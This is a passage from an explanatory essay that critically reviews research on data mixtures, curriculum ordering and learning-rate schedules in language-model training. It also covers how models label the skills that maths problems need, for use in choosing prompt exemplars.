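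Groups might also affect each other because a model has limited capacity. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a theory in which all groups share common basic skills, such as grammar and arithmetic, and differ in their rarer ones. A model learns the basic skills from almost any mixture, so changing the proportions mostly changes which rare skills it has the capacity to learn. If limited capacity were the only cause, harmful effects should fade in larger models. But critiques hurt performance on multi-hop questions by 9 to 12 points at every size Siboni and Rostami tested, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They were fine-tuning finished models, however, and the theory may fit pre-training better, since a model has far more to learn at that stage.

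## Whether teaching prerequisites first helps

Most of the evidence for skills graphs concerns which groups of training data to include and how much of each to use. Teachers who talk about prerequisites usually mean the order in which things are taught. The four mixtures that beat training on the target alone had equal, fixed shares. Skill-It also used one fixed mixture for the 23 task categories from Natural Instructions and another for RedPajama. None of these results shows that the model should see any group first.

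Skill-It changed its data mixture during training on LEGO, and this worked better than a fixed mixture. But changing each skill's share over time also changes the total amount of data the model gets for that skill. A clean test of order would train every model on the same examples and change only their sequence.

### Easy to hard, hard to easy, or all together

Chen and colleagues came close to such a test with two baselines. They ranked the data groups by the pre-trained model's average loss on them, then trained on one group after another, either from the lowest loss to the highest or the reverse. Both schedules drew on a dataset with equal numbers of examples of each skill, so balanced sampling is the natural comparison. These are the percentages of correct answers on LEGO after 6,000 steps, where guessing would give 50%:

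| Schedule | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 | Skill 4 | Skill 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 100 | 75.2 | 52.2 | 51.0 | 54.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard to easy | 100 | 90.2 | 88.2 | 73.2 | 62.4 | 82.8 |
| Balanced | 100 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 98.5 |

The easy-to-hard schedule did worst. With this schedule, the model learned skill 1, learned skill 2 in some runs, and scored close to chance on the rest.

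However, the "easy to hard" order may not have run from skill 1 to skill 5. A model that has never trained on LEGO presumably can't solve any of its questions, and samples of the five skills look almost the same, so ranking the skills by the model's losses may have put them in a more or less arbitrary order. A better test would train on the skills in the order of the reasoning chain.

The schedules probably also differed in how much training each group received. When Chen and colleagues dropped each group completely before moving to the next, the model forgot what it had learned, so they mixed earlier data back in, with the fraction set to 0.4. A group introduced early therefore stays in the data longer, and probably gets more training in total, than one introduced at the end. On LEGO, the hard-to-easy schedule would keep the hard questions in the data while the model learned the easy skills,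 and afterwards too. The easy-to-hard schedule would introduce the hardest questions only in the last phase. This difference could explain why the hard-to-easy order did better.

The results on Natural Instructions fit this explanation. The average loss was 2.304 from easy to hard, 2.317 from hard to easy, and 2.115 with balanced sampling. The difference between the first two is well within the variation between runs, but the order had large effects on single categories. The loss on describing code in words was 0.126 with easy categories first and 1.232 with hard ones first. On irony detection it was 3.889 with easy categories first and 2.099 with hard ones first. The easy-first schedule did better on eight of the nine categories where balanced sampling reached a loss below 2, and the hard-first schedule did better on eight of the other fourteen. If a category's final loss is a rough guide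 to its place in the easy-to-hard order, the categories trained first tended to end up with lower loss, as one would expect if early groups simply got more training.

On three-digit addition, the average loss was 0.015 with easy-to-hard training, 0.395 with hard-to-easy training and 0.012 with balanced sampling. Easy-to-hard training beat its reverse but did no better than balanced sampling. Nearly all of the hard-to-easy loss was on the hundreds digit, where the average was 1.141 and the standard deviation was 1.126. Guessing at random among ten digits gives a loss of 2.3, so the model probably mastered the hundreds digit in some runs and failed completely in others.

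Gradients can explain the forgetting. If group B's gradient conflicts with group A's, training only on B raises the loss on A, and there is no data from A to lower it again. But the forgetting fits less well with the view that later skills contain earlier ones. On Gagné's account, a child who practises two-digit addition keeps practising single-digit sums. Likewise, if the model works out the third letter of a LEGO chain by first working out the first and second, training on skill 3 should help preserve skills 1 and 2. The model might still keep the calculation but lose the ability to report its intermediate results, so forgetting doesn't rule out that it reuses skills.

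### A mixture can contain its own curriculum

Balanced sampling may do well because a model can learn skills in order even when the training data is mixed. Early in training, it learns from the easy examples, and the harder ones may then become learnable. The developer only has to make sure the mixture includes easy examples.

*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) trained a standard transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to apply four functions in a row, each to the result of the one before. The model failed to learn the task when every training example required four functions, but succeeded when the training data was an equal mixture of examples with one, two and four functions.

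This is the closest result here to a strict prerequisite, but the model needed simpler examples only somewhere in its training data, not necessarily first. The researchers also tested training in separate stages, using a simplified transformer that matched their mathematical theory. They trained it on one function, then two, four, eight and sixteen, and its loss on each length fell to zero by the end of that stage. A similar model trained on a mixture of lengths learned to apply eight functions perfectly, so both staging and mixing can work.

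The conditions are narrow. The task is artificial, and the training set had only 100,000 examples. The standard model was an encoder, which doesn't write text from left to right as a chatbot does. Its failure when trained only on four-function examples doesn't rule out success with more training. None of these experiments shows a language model that learns a task when its components come first but fails when they arrive mixed together, which would be much stronger evidence for teaching prerequisites first.

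### Sorting the data for pre-training

Researchers have tried easy-to-hard training for decades. Classic examples include Jeffrey Elman's 1993 work on "starting small" and *Curriculum Learning*, a 2009 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. In *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020), Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur trained image classifiers on randomly ordered pictures and found that networks of the same family learned the pictures in broadly the same order. A curriculum could change that order. To help, then, a developer's curriculum has to be better than the order the network would follow without one.

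Recent studies of language-model pre-training give mixed results. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues trained more than 200 models on up to 100 billion tokens, using six measures of difficulty. Their most useful experiment separates the effect of order from the effect of selection. When training on an easy-to-hard curriculum stops early, the model never sees the hardest texts, many of which may be junk. For three curricula in which performance had peaked early, the researchers took the data seen before the peak, shuffled it and trained again. This worked better than training on a random sample of all the data, so leaving out the hard texts helped. Training on the same data in curriculum order worked better still, so the order seems to have helped too.

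I expect some of that second gain to be luck. The researchers chose these curricula because they had peaked early, and then cut the data at the peak. Picking the best point on an uneven curve favors the ordered run unless the researchers also pick the shuffled run's best point.

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained models on the same data in different orders. They trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens in four orders: random, by the age at which people learn the words, by word frequency, and by verb variety. They trained billion-parameter models only in random order and by verb variety. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of grammar test, on questions with words like "who" and "what", by about 9 percentage points on average at the end of training. The smallest models gained the most, and the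 410-million-parameter model showed no benefit. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on another grammar test by about 14 points.

Elgaar and Amiri also reversed the verb-variety order for a small model, which is a good control because it keeps the same examples and measure of difficulty. The reversed order had lower accuracy for most of training and ended without the advantage, so the direction of the order mattered for that model.

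But the benefit of sorting isn't good evidence that the model was building on prerequisites. The texts with the lowest scores, which came first, tended to be code, structured data and specialised vocabulary. These may be easy to predict, but they are an odd place to start learning English grammar. Sorting also changed which sources the model saw at each stage. Sorting by frequency put more material from GitHub and StackExchange early, medical abstracts near the middle, and general web pages late. Some of the benefit at small sizes came from avoiding damage. With random order, the small models' loss began to rise late in training, when a warning sign also appeared in their output layer. The sorted orders largely avoided this sign. With budgets of 10 to 60 billion tokens, the four orders gave similar results.

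### Late data and the falling learning rate

Changes in the learning rate complicate experiments on data order more generally. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, so an example changes the model less when it arrives late than it would have earlier. An easy-to-hard curriculum therefore reduces the effect of the hard examples, which come last.

In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of web text, either shuffled or sorted from low to high quality. With a constant learning rate, the sorted data gave a clearly lower validation loss. With the usual falling rates, most of that advantage disappeared, and sorting helped less when the rate fell more steeply or for longer. In their standard setting, the rate fell from 0.003 to 0.00001,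 so by the end an update was about 300 times smaller for the same gradient.

The falling learning rate is meant to reduce the noise that comes from training on small batches. Luo and colleagues found that averaging the parameters of several copies of the model saved late in training provides much of this benefit. With averaging and a gentler fall in the learning rate, sorting the data raised the average benchmark score by 1.64% over ordinary shuffled training. They sorted by quality, though, so the result is evidence about when to train on good data, not about prerequisites.

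*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) shows that the learning rate can even reverse which order is best. The researchers took a 630-million-parameter model that had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, and trained it on 21 billion more. In one set of runs, 10% of these were maths. They could put all the maths in the last tenth of this training, or start earlier and dilute it. If maths makes up a share α of the tokens overall, and a constant share γ from the moment it first appears, it has to appear after a fraction

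1 − α/γ

of the training. With α = 10%, a final phase of pure maths starts 90% of the way through, and a phase that is half maths starts 80% of the way through.

When the learning rate fell throughout training, introducing maths earlier, mixed with other data, gave a lower loss on maths, but when the rate stayed constant, training on pure maths at the end worked best. The same reversal appeared with 25% and 48% maths and in a different type of model. Losses were lowest when the rate stayed high after the maths was introduced and fell only near the end.

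Similarly, *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a test that raised the share of curated data in the last 10% of training. This helped when the learning rate stayed high until that point and then dropped. With a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually from near the start, the model scored slightly lower with the extra curated data than without it. Under the published settings, the cosine rate would have fallen to about 12% of its peak by the time the extra curated data arrived. The developers suspect that the low rate kept the model from adapting enough, but they haven't tested this yet.

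*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) suggests testing a finished model on the batches it trained on, in the order it saw them, and putting the best data at the point in training where the loss on these batches is lowest. That point depends on the learning-rate schedule and can come well before the end of training.

A failed easy-to-hard curriculum is therefore weak evidence against teaching prerequisites first, unless the researchers also tried it with a constant learning rate. A successful curriculum needs the same check, because one order can beat another just by putting the most useful data when the updates are large. Chen and colleagues give a learning rate for their LEGO runs but don't say whether it fell, so a falling learning rate could be another reason the easy-to-hard order did so badly.

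### A school syllabus for a language model

All of these pre-training studies sort texts by some measure of difficulty or quality. *CurLL* is closer to Gagné's idea because it takes its order from school curricula. It draws more than 1,300 skills from the American Head Start framework for children under five and the Cambridge primary curriculum for older children. The skills range from responding to other people in conversation to digital literacy, and they are grouped into five stages, numbered 0 to 4, covering ages 5 to 10.

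The researchers then used Gemma 3, a language model with 27 billion parameters, to write 23.4 billion tokens of training text. For each piece, they gave it a skill, a word that children of that age know, and a format, such as a short story or a dialogue. Some examples contain questions about the content of a passage, some use a passage to test a skill, and some pair a simple instruction with a response. The stages grow from 2.1 billion tokens at stage 0 to 6.8 billion at stage 4. The texts also become harder to read on average, though stages 1 and 2 are about equally difficult.

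The same model predicted the edges of the skills graph, and the researchers acknowledge that some are wrong. For example, one edge makes a stage 2 English skill a prerequisite for a stage 1 science skill. The experiment tests the order of school years, not the graph, because the researchers didn't use the graph to write the data or order the training.

The researchers trained 135-million-parameter models from scratch on a single stage, on several stages shuffled together (joint training), or on the same stages one after another. Gemma graded the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the scores after training on all five stages, averaged over the three kinds of test.

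| Training | Stage 0 tests | Stage 1 tests | Stage 2 tests | Stage 3 tests | Stage 4 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 4.25 | 3.85 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 3.26 |
| One stage after another | 3.85 | 3.73 | 3.59 | 3.55 | 3.48 |

Staged training in school order gave better results than joint training on the last stage but worse results on the early ones. Joint training had a slightly higher average across all five stages, 3.71 compared with 3.64. Staged training therefore offers no advantage to a developer who wants a model with every skill, but one who only cares about the most advanced skills might prefer it.

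The stage 4 results are the most encouraging for prerequisites. On instructions, the model scored 3.55 after training on stage 4 alone, 3.46 after joint training and 3.78 after training on the stages in order. On questions that test a skill, the scores were 2.89, 2.88 and 3.05. All three models saw the same stage 4 data, so the data from earlier stages helped only when the model trained on it first. This comparison does not count the staged model's earlier training, just as Gagné did not count his pupils' earlier learning. Counting all tokens, the staged model had more than three times as much training as the model that saw only stage 4.

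The staged model also did better on material it hadn't reached yet. After stages 0 to 3, it scored 3.34 on stage 4 instructions, compared with 3.14 for joint training on the same data and 3.07 for training on stage 3 alone. (I leave out the comprehension questions here because ten of the thirteen rows in their published table are copies of the instruction results, apparently by mistake.)

But the staged model had also just finished training on stage 4, the stage most like the test. Staged training puts all the stage 4 examples at the end, when the model has no time to forget them, instead of spreading them over the whole run as joint training does. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained only on stage 4 had also just seen that data and still scored lower. The earlier stages might have helped in any order, though, by giving the model more practice at reading and writing.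 The differences are also small, each comes from a single training run, and the paper gives a base learning rate but not how the rate changed over the stages.

The researchers used the graph to examine forgetting. Compared with joint training, physical development was the stage 0 skill that suffered most when the model moved on to stage 1. Digital literacy was the stage 1 skill that suffered most when stage 2 followed. Both have unusually few outgoing edges in the graph, which means few later skills depend on them. A model would plausibly retain a skill that later lessons keep using. However, these are only two cases, and lessons on physical development may have little in common with later lessons on maths or science. In that case the model would forget them for lack of similar practice, whether or not later skills depended on them.

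### Scrambling the graph

Scrambling the order of the prerequisites while keeping the rest of the schedule the same would test whether the prerequisites themselves matter. For *CurLL*, this would mean training models on stages 0 to 3 in each of the 24 possible orders and always finishing with stage 4, with the same number of steps and the same learning rate at each point. Every model would then have the same total training and would have trained on stage 4 most recently. If order made no difference, the school order would have a 1 in 24 chance (about 4%) of scoring highest, so that result would be fairly good evidence that the school order helps. Some orders would put material similar to stage 4 just before it, and comparing them would help show whether earlier stages help because they resemble stage 4 or because stage 4 depends on them.

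As a control for a method like Skill-It, the developer would rewire the edges at random while keeping the total weight that enters and leaves each skill. Removing the edges, as Chen and colleagues did, is a weaker control because it also changes how unevenly the method samples skills, so a worse result doesn't show that the edges pointed to the right skills.

Even a correct prerequisite graph can do worse than a scrambled one if the schedule uses it badly. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* that an agent learning the video game Craftax passed their thresholds on four advanced skills in all three runs with a scrambled graph and in none of three with the real one. With the real graph, the scheduler could set 27 later skills as direct targets only after the agent learned to enter the mines reliably, and the agent never did.

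## How language models label the skills a maths problem needs

A skills graph is useful during training, whereas skill labels can help a model after training. Didolkar and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, write skill labels, which they use to choose exemplars.

### From thousands of names to a short list

The researchers used two datasets. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH contains competition problems in seven topics, such as algebra and number theory. Each has at least 7,000 training problems with worked solutions.

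First, GPT-4 gave each training problem one skill name and a reason for it. The prompt asked for a very descriptive name and included the problem but not its solution. This produced about 500 different names for GSM8K and about 5,000 for MATH (the counts for the seven topics add up to 4,548). On average, a MATH name therefore covered fewer than two of the 7,500 training problems, too few to supply a prompt with eight exemplars.

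Next, GPT-4 grouped similar names from the list and named each group, which left 22 skills for GSM8K and 117 for MATH. The published prompt for this step contains only the names, so GPT-4 grouped them without referring to the problems. It then labeled each training problem with a skill from the shorter list. The researchers stored a random selection of solved problems under each label.

For each new problem, the model is given the list of skills with example questions, picks one skill and gives a reason. It then receives randomly chosen exemplars with that label (eight in the main experiments), followed by the problem.

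One problem asks for the radius of the circle inscribed in a triangle whose area and perimeter are the same number. GPT-4 first called the skill `understanding_of_triangle_properties_and_circle_radius_calculation`, a name that hardly any other problem would share. After the grouping, the label became `understanding_of_triangles`. (The published list doesn't contain this label. The closest one under geometry is `triangle_geometry_skills`.)

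More exemplars match the shorter label, but it leaves out the inscribed circle. Lines from the circle's centre to the corners divide the triangle into three smaller ones, each with the radius r as its height, so the area is r times half the perimeter. If the area and perimeter are equal, r must be 2. One published exemplar for `triangle_geometry_skills` involves finding the ratio of the areas on either side of an angle bisector, and its solution doesn't use this area formula.

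The grouping also left near-duplicates. The published list for GSM8K, which has 20 names instead of 22, includes both `percentage_calculation` and `percentage_calculations`, and both `multiplication_and_addition` and `addition_and_multiplication`. The duplicates probably do little harm, since either label leads to suitable exemplars, but GPT-4 distinguished fewer skills than the list has names.

### Four ways to choose exemplars

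To test the labels, Didolkar and colleagues had GPT-4 solve the 5,000 test problems in MATH. They used chain-of-thought prompting, which gives the model examples solved step by step, and changed only which examples the prompt contained.

| Exemplars | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary: the same few for every problem | 42.2% |
| Complex: chosen for their long solutions | 50.30% |
| Same broad topic as the problem | 50.31% |
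| Same skill label as the problem | 53.88% |

The researchers report a gain of 11.6 points from the first row to the last. Most of that gain doesn't require skill labels, because the topics come with the dataset. Using exemplars from the same topic gains 8.1 points over using the ordinary ones, and skill labels add another 3.6.

The 3.6-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It amounts to about 180 more correct answers, and skill-matched exemplars beat topic-matched ones in all seven topics, by margins from 2.3 points in geometry to 5.2 in algebra.

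The researchers tested random exemplars from the training set, a natural control, only on GSM8K. GPT-4 got 93.00% of those problems right with ordinary exemplars, 92.87% with random ones and 94.31% with skill-matched ones. The test set has about 1,300 problems, so the lead over random exemplars is about 19 problems, which could be chance. Skill-matched exemplars did better on 11 of the 18 skills compared, which could also be chance, since 18 fair coin flips give at least 11 heads about a quarter of the time.

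Another way to choose exemplars is to turn each problem into an embedding and pick the exemplars closest to the new problem. On GSM8K with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, this method scored 76.8%, compared with 82.03% for skill labels. The gap of about five points makes sense if problems with similar wording often need different reasoning. But the researchers don't report how GPT-3.5 did with ordinary or random exemplars, so the embedding method may have been no better than random selection. They also didn't run this comparison on MATH.

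The gain on MATH may well come from using exemplars that are more similar to the new problem. For "Compute sin 210°", matching by skill label retrieved "Compute sin 510°" and "Compute tan(−3645°)". GPT-4 solved the problem with these exemplars and failed with topic-matched ones. Any method that divides the training set into 117 groups instead of seven will tend to find closer exemplars, whether or not the groups have sensible names. A good control would be to cluster the embeddings into 117 groups and draw exemplars from those.

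Results depend on which model writes the labels. When GPT-3.5 named and grouped the skills, accuracy on MATH was 51.9%, and the gain over using topics was less than half what GPT-4's labels gave. GPT-3.5's names were often broader than GPT-4's. For a problem about seating ten politicians at a round table, GPT-3.5 wrote `counting_and_probability`, while GPT-4 wrote `circular_permutation_combinatorics`. Mixtral, a weaker model with openly available parameters, could name skills but put them all in one group, and Llama 2 couldn't give sensible names.

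### Code, a weaker model and other datasets

Researchers sometimes prompt a model to solve a maths problem by writing a short Python program that calculates the answer. With four such programs as examples, GPT-4 got 52.0% of 500 MATH problems right. Didolkar and colleagues replaced three of the programs with ordinary worked solutions that matched the problem's skill, and accuracy rose to 59.32%. (They state the gain as 7.52 points, but their results give 7.32.) With seven matched solutions and one program, accuracy was 62.00%. The researchers don't report a test with unmatched worked solutions, so some of the gain may come from showing the model solutions in words as well as code.

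The researchers also gave GPT-4's exemplars to Mixtral, which scored 26.1% on MATH with topic-matched exemplars and 28.4% with skill-matched ones. When Mixtral answered each problem four times and its most common answer was scored, the results rose to 30.8% and 32.4%, compared with 28.4% for ordinary exemplars. The researchers conclude that GPT-4's labels are "broadly comprehensible" to other models. But GPT-4 had also labeled the test problems, so Mixtral did not have to identify the skill each one needed. The result shows that the exemplars suit a weaker model, but provides little evidence about whether that model understands the labels.

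Exemplars from GSM8K also helped GPT-4 with six other sets of word problems. It did better than with ordinary exemplars on all six, by 1.2 points on average, but it was already above 91% on each. The smallest gain was one problem out of 600. For this experiment the researchers used the roughly 500 skill names from before the grouping, because the other datasets contain more finely divided types of problem. GSM8K has about 14 problems per original name, usually enough for the four exemplars used here.

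### One label for several skills

Many problems need more than one skill. One problem in the MATH dataset asks how many diagonals a convex hexagon has. Each corner has three diagonals, because two of the other five corners are its neighbours, so the answer is 6 × 3 / 2 = 9. GPT-4 answered correctly when it was given exemplars matched to the problem's topic. When it was given exemplars for counting and number theory, it correctly divided by two but counted four diagonals at each corner, and answered 12. Didolkar and colleagues describe the error as a failure in a secondary skill, knowing the properties of a hexagon, that the problem's single label didn't cover.

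GPT-4 sorted mistakes into errors in the main skill, in secondary skills and in calculation. All three kinds were rarer with skill-matched exemplars than with topic-matched ones, though the researchers had expected skill-matched exemplars to help mostly with the main skill. This fits the idea that closer exemplars are more helpful in general, but GPT-4 was judging its own solutions and the categories overlap.

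Exemplars with the same label can also be redundant. *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that exemplars which look different may all show the same skill. Its method, which chooses exemplars together as a set, did better than finding the nearest neighbours of each question.

Later work gives a problem several labels. In *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters splits a worked solution into steps and gives each step a skill from a fixed list. In a problem about the roots of f(f(x)) = 0, for example, the first step gets the label "factoring" because it factors f. If the model writes a name that isn't on the list, the closest listed name replaces it. These labels are more precise, but the model is given a correct solution, whereas GPT-4 had to predict which skills a solution would need.

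### The claim about metacognition

Didolkar and colleagues use "metacognitive knowledge" to mean knowledge of one's own thinking and of "learning-relevant properties of information or data". They claim to give evidence that today's best language models have such knowledge, "including ability to name skills and procedures to apply given a task". Specifically, they want a catalogue of the skills a model applies to maths questions, as the model itself labels them.

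They argue that GPT-4 labels problems with sensible skill names, and that exemplars chosen by these names improve its answers, so the names must be meaningful and relevant to its reasoning. They don't claim to have observed that reasoning. The leading models' parameters are secret, so the researchers "just go ahead and ask" the model.

The two halves of the definition need different evidence. A teacher can see that a question is about percentages without knowing how any particular pupil will solve it. This is knowledge about the question, and the experiments are good evidence that GPT-4 has it. Saying that GPT-4 also has knowledge of its own thinking is a stronger claim. GPT-4 named the skills without first solving the problems, so it had no reasoning of its own to describe. The labels also helped Mixtral, which suggests that much of what they capture is about the problems rather than GPT-4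 in particular.

The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) uses "metacognition" more broadly, to cover monitoring and control, including a model's estimates of its own competence. By that definition, naming a skill is at most a small part of metacognition.

### When matched exemplars help small models

GPT-4's 54% on MATH dates from a version of the model released in 2023, and much smaller models now do better. He, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptMI*, tested skill-matched exemplars on five models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. They used the skill lists from the GPT-4 experiments and had GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, choose up to five skills for each problem. The prompt then contained five exemplars, with at least one for each skill where possible. These are the percentages of correct answers on MATH:

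| Model | Fixed | Random | Skill-matched | AdaptMI | AdaptMI+ | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.8 | 53.3 | 53.0 | 56.4 | 57.2 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.6 | 66.1 | 66.9 | 67.8 | 69.1 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.7 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 75.9 | 76.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.8 | 13.7 | 13.4 | 16.2 | 19.8 | 19.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.2 | 41.3 | 45.9 | 49.8 | 49.4 | 44.1 |

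Choosing exemplars by skill worked no better overall than using the same five exemplars for every problem. It clearly beat choosing them at random only on the larger Llama model. On GSM8K, skill-matched exemplars scored about 5 points lower than random ones for three of the five models and roughly the same for the other two.

He and colleagues found that these averages hide better results on difficult questions and worse results on easy ones. To sort the questions, they had each small model answer them with fixed exemplars. They then graded the answers with a reward model, a separate model that scores the steps of a solution, and counted a question as difficult if its answer got a low score.

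This way of sorting favors the fixed exemplars on easy questions, because a question counts as easy only if the model answered it correctly with those exemplars. With any other prompt, the model will miss some easy questions that it first got right by luck, and solve some difficult ones that it first missed by bad luck. Comparing skill-matched with random exemplars is fairer, since neither was used to sort the questions.

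| Model | Questions | Fixed | Random | Skill-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | difficult | 29.8 | 31.2 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | easy | 90.2 | 87.6 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | difficult | 42.9 | 43.4 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | easy | 92.4 | 91.8 | 90.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | difficult | 60.7 | 60.8 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | easy | 96.2 | 95.3 | 94.1 |

The pattern is weaker but still present when skill-matched exemplars are compared with random ones. Skill-matched exemplars raise scores by 1.8 to 4.5 points on difficult questions and lower them by 1.2 to 6.6 points on easy ones. For the smallest Qwen model, the drop on easy MATH questions is about 70% as large as it is against fixed exemplars. On GSM8K, it is a little over half as large.

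To avoid the bias, the researchers also sorted the questions by how many attempts Qwen2.5-3B needed to solve them without exemplars. Skill-matched exemplars did worse than fixed ones on questions that took one or two attempts, and better on the rest. The difference disappeared when the researchers used MATH's human-assigned difficulty levels instead. The effect seems to depend on how hard a question is for the particular model.

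Relevant exemplars can sometimes hurt, as in a question about a point with two negative coordinates that lies 6 units from the x-axis and 15 units from (8, 3). Two values of x fit these distances, 20 and −4, and only −4 is negative. Qwen2.5-7B chose −4 when given fixed exemplars. When given exemplars of algebraic skills, it found both values but did not apply the condition that both coordinates are negative. Qwen2.5-3B's solutions also became longer with skill-matched exemplars at every level of difficulty. He and colleagues compare this to a pupil who overthinks when given too much information. That explanation is plausible but hard to establish from a few cases.

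Their remedy, AdaptMI, uses skill-matched exemplars for difficult questions and fixed ones for easy questions. It beat fixed exemplars by 1.2 to 3.6 points on MATH. One might object that this just gives the model a second try at questions it probably got wrong, which could help with any exemplars. The published results allow a rough check. About 62% of the questions were difficult for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so a second try with random exemplars would have added about

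0.62 × (31.2 − 29.8) = 0.9 points,

compared with 3.6 for skill-matched exemplars. For the two larger Qwen models, random exemplars would have added about 0.3 and 0.1 points, compared with 1.2 for skill-matched ones. So the skill labels account for most of AdaptMI's gain on these models. This is cleaner evidence for their usefulness than the 11.6 points for GPT-4, although the gain is much smaller.

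In AdaptMI+, GPT-4o-mini reads the small model's answer to a difficult question, identifies the missing skills, and supplies exemplars for only those. This usually improves results further. But GPT-4o-mini also checks whether the answer is correct, so part of the improvement may come from having a stronger model check the work. Similar gains are also possible without skill labels. On three of the five models, using fixed exemplars and taking the most common of five answers scored within 0.4 points of AdaptMI+.

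### Do newer models need exemplars?

Neither set of experiments compared the accuracy of these prompts with that of a prompt without exemplars. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) made that comparison on GSM8K and MATH in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They first found that common scoring software for GSM8K took the last number in a response as the answer, even when the model had boxed its answer earlier. Exemplars had seemed to help partly because they taught models to write answers in a format that the software scored correctly.

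With the scoring corrected, most recent models did at least as well without exemplars as with them, whether the exemplars were random, similar to the problem or had long solutions. Replacing half of the exemplars' text with "XXX" made little difference to Qwen2.5-72B's results. Older and weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B, did benefit from exemplars.

Format could also explain part of GPT-4's original improvement on MATH. Exemplars from the MATH training set show how MATH answers should look, and the ordinary exemplars may not have done so. This could account for some of the 8.1-point gap between ordinary and topic-matched exemplars. It can't easily explain the 3.6-point gap between topic-matched and skill-matched exemplars, because both kinds come from the same training set.

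Cheng and colleagues didn't test skill-matched exemplars. On difficult questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.9 points higher with skill-matched exemplars than with random ones, but a model that does better without exemplars might have gained as much from having none. Comparing Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy with and without exemplars on the same questions would show whether this is the case.

For models that write out long chains of reasoning, another approach is to replace exemplars with short instructions. Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive Reuse*, had a 70-billion-parameter model solve problems, review its solutions and write down "behaviors", each with a name and an instruction. One behavior, `systematic_counting`, is an instruction to count possibilities digit by digit without overlap. A thousand MATH problems yielded 785 behaviors. Models given relevant behaviors in the prompt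 solved problems with up to 46% fewer tokens, at similar or better accuracy.

These behaviors can more plausibly be called knowledge of the model's own thinking than the earlier labels can, because the model extracts them from reasoning it has written. But the MATH experiment doesn't test whether a model can pick the skill it needs, because the researchers retrieved behaviors by the dataset's seven topics, each of which has 91 to 144 behaviors. Their baseline had no behaviors, so we can't tell how much of the saving came from the content of the instructions. A useful control would be a prompt with behaviors from the wrong topic, or one that only asked for a shorter solution.

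They also had the model extract behaviors from its own earlier attempts at a question, then try the same question again. On problems from the AIME, a difficult American maths competition, this method was up to 10% more accurate than asking the model to criticise and revise its earlier solution. However, the model extracted behaviors from 16 attempts at each question, but revised only one attempt in the comparison.

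## How to tell whether a skill label is correct

When GPT-4 labels a maths problem `percentages`, the label can be correct by at least four standards:

1. Experts would give the problem the same label.
2. The same model would give it again on another run, and other models would give it too.
3. It helps predict which problems a model or a student will get right.
4. Acting on it improves something, such as the choice of exemplars.

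A label can meet one of these and fail another. Imagine 100 problems about percentages. Half ask for a percentage of a number, such as 15% of 80, and a model gets 95% of them right. The other half work backwards: "A coat costs $80 after a 20% discount. What was the original price?" The model gets only 45% of these right, because it often adds 20% of $80 and answers $96 instead of $100. Here are three ways to label the problems:

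| Label | Experts agree | Stable | Predicts mistakes | Good exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `percentages` for all 100 | yes | yes | no | half the time |
| `contains_original` for the backwards problems | no | yes | yes | yes |
| `reverse_percentages` for the backwards problems on one run, `finding_original_price` on the next | yes | no | yes | yes |

The first label fits every problem, but it would lead us to expect 70% accuracy on both the easy half and the hard half. The second label only marks problems that contain the word "original". No teacher would call that a skill, but it separates the two halves perfectly. In the third row, a good labeling looks unstable because one skill has two names.

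### Agreement with experts

Education researchers have the most experience with the first standard. They use the term "knowledge component" for a unit of knowledge or skill that they infer from how students do on related questions. Teachers traditionally decided which components each question needs, and several groups have now compared human labels with language models' labels.

In *Automated Knowledge Component Generation for Interpretable Knowledge Tracing in Coding Problems* (2025), two people with experience teaching Java judged the labels of 50 programming problems. They considered 93.2% of the model-written labels relevant, compared with 92.5% for a human-made baseline. They agreed on 89.3% of the judgements, but they would have agreed on about 87% if each had approved 93.2% of the labels at random. So although both considered most of the labels relevant, they hardly agreed on which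 ones were irrelevant.

Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) ran a larger check in *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*. They had GPT-4o solve about 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks step by step and name the skill used in each step. Human reviewers checked 640 of these skills and judged 95.7% relevant. When other models did the checking, the share was about as high on questions GPT-4o got wrong as on those it got right, so a model can apparently recognise what a question is about without being able to answer it.

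But relevance is an easy standard to meet. The label `arithmetic`, for example, is relevant to almost every problem in GSM8K but gives very little information about any of them.

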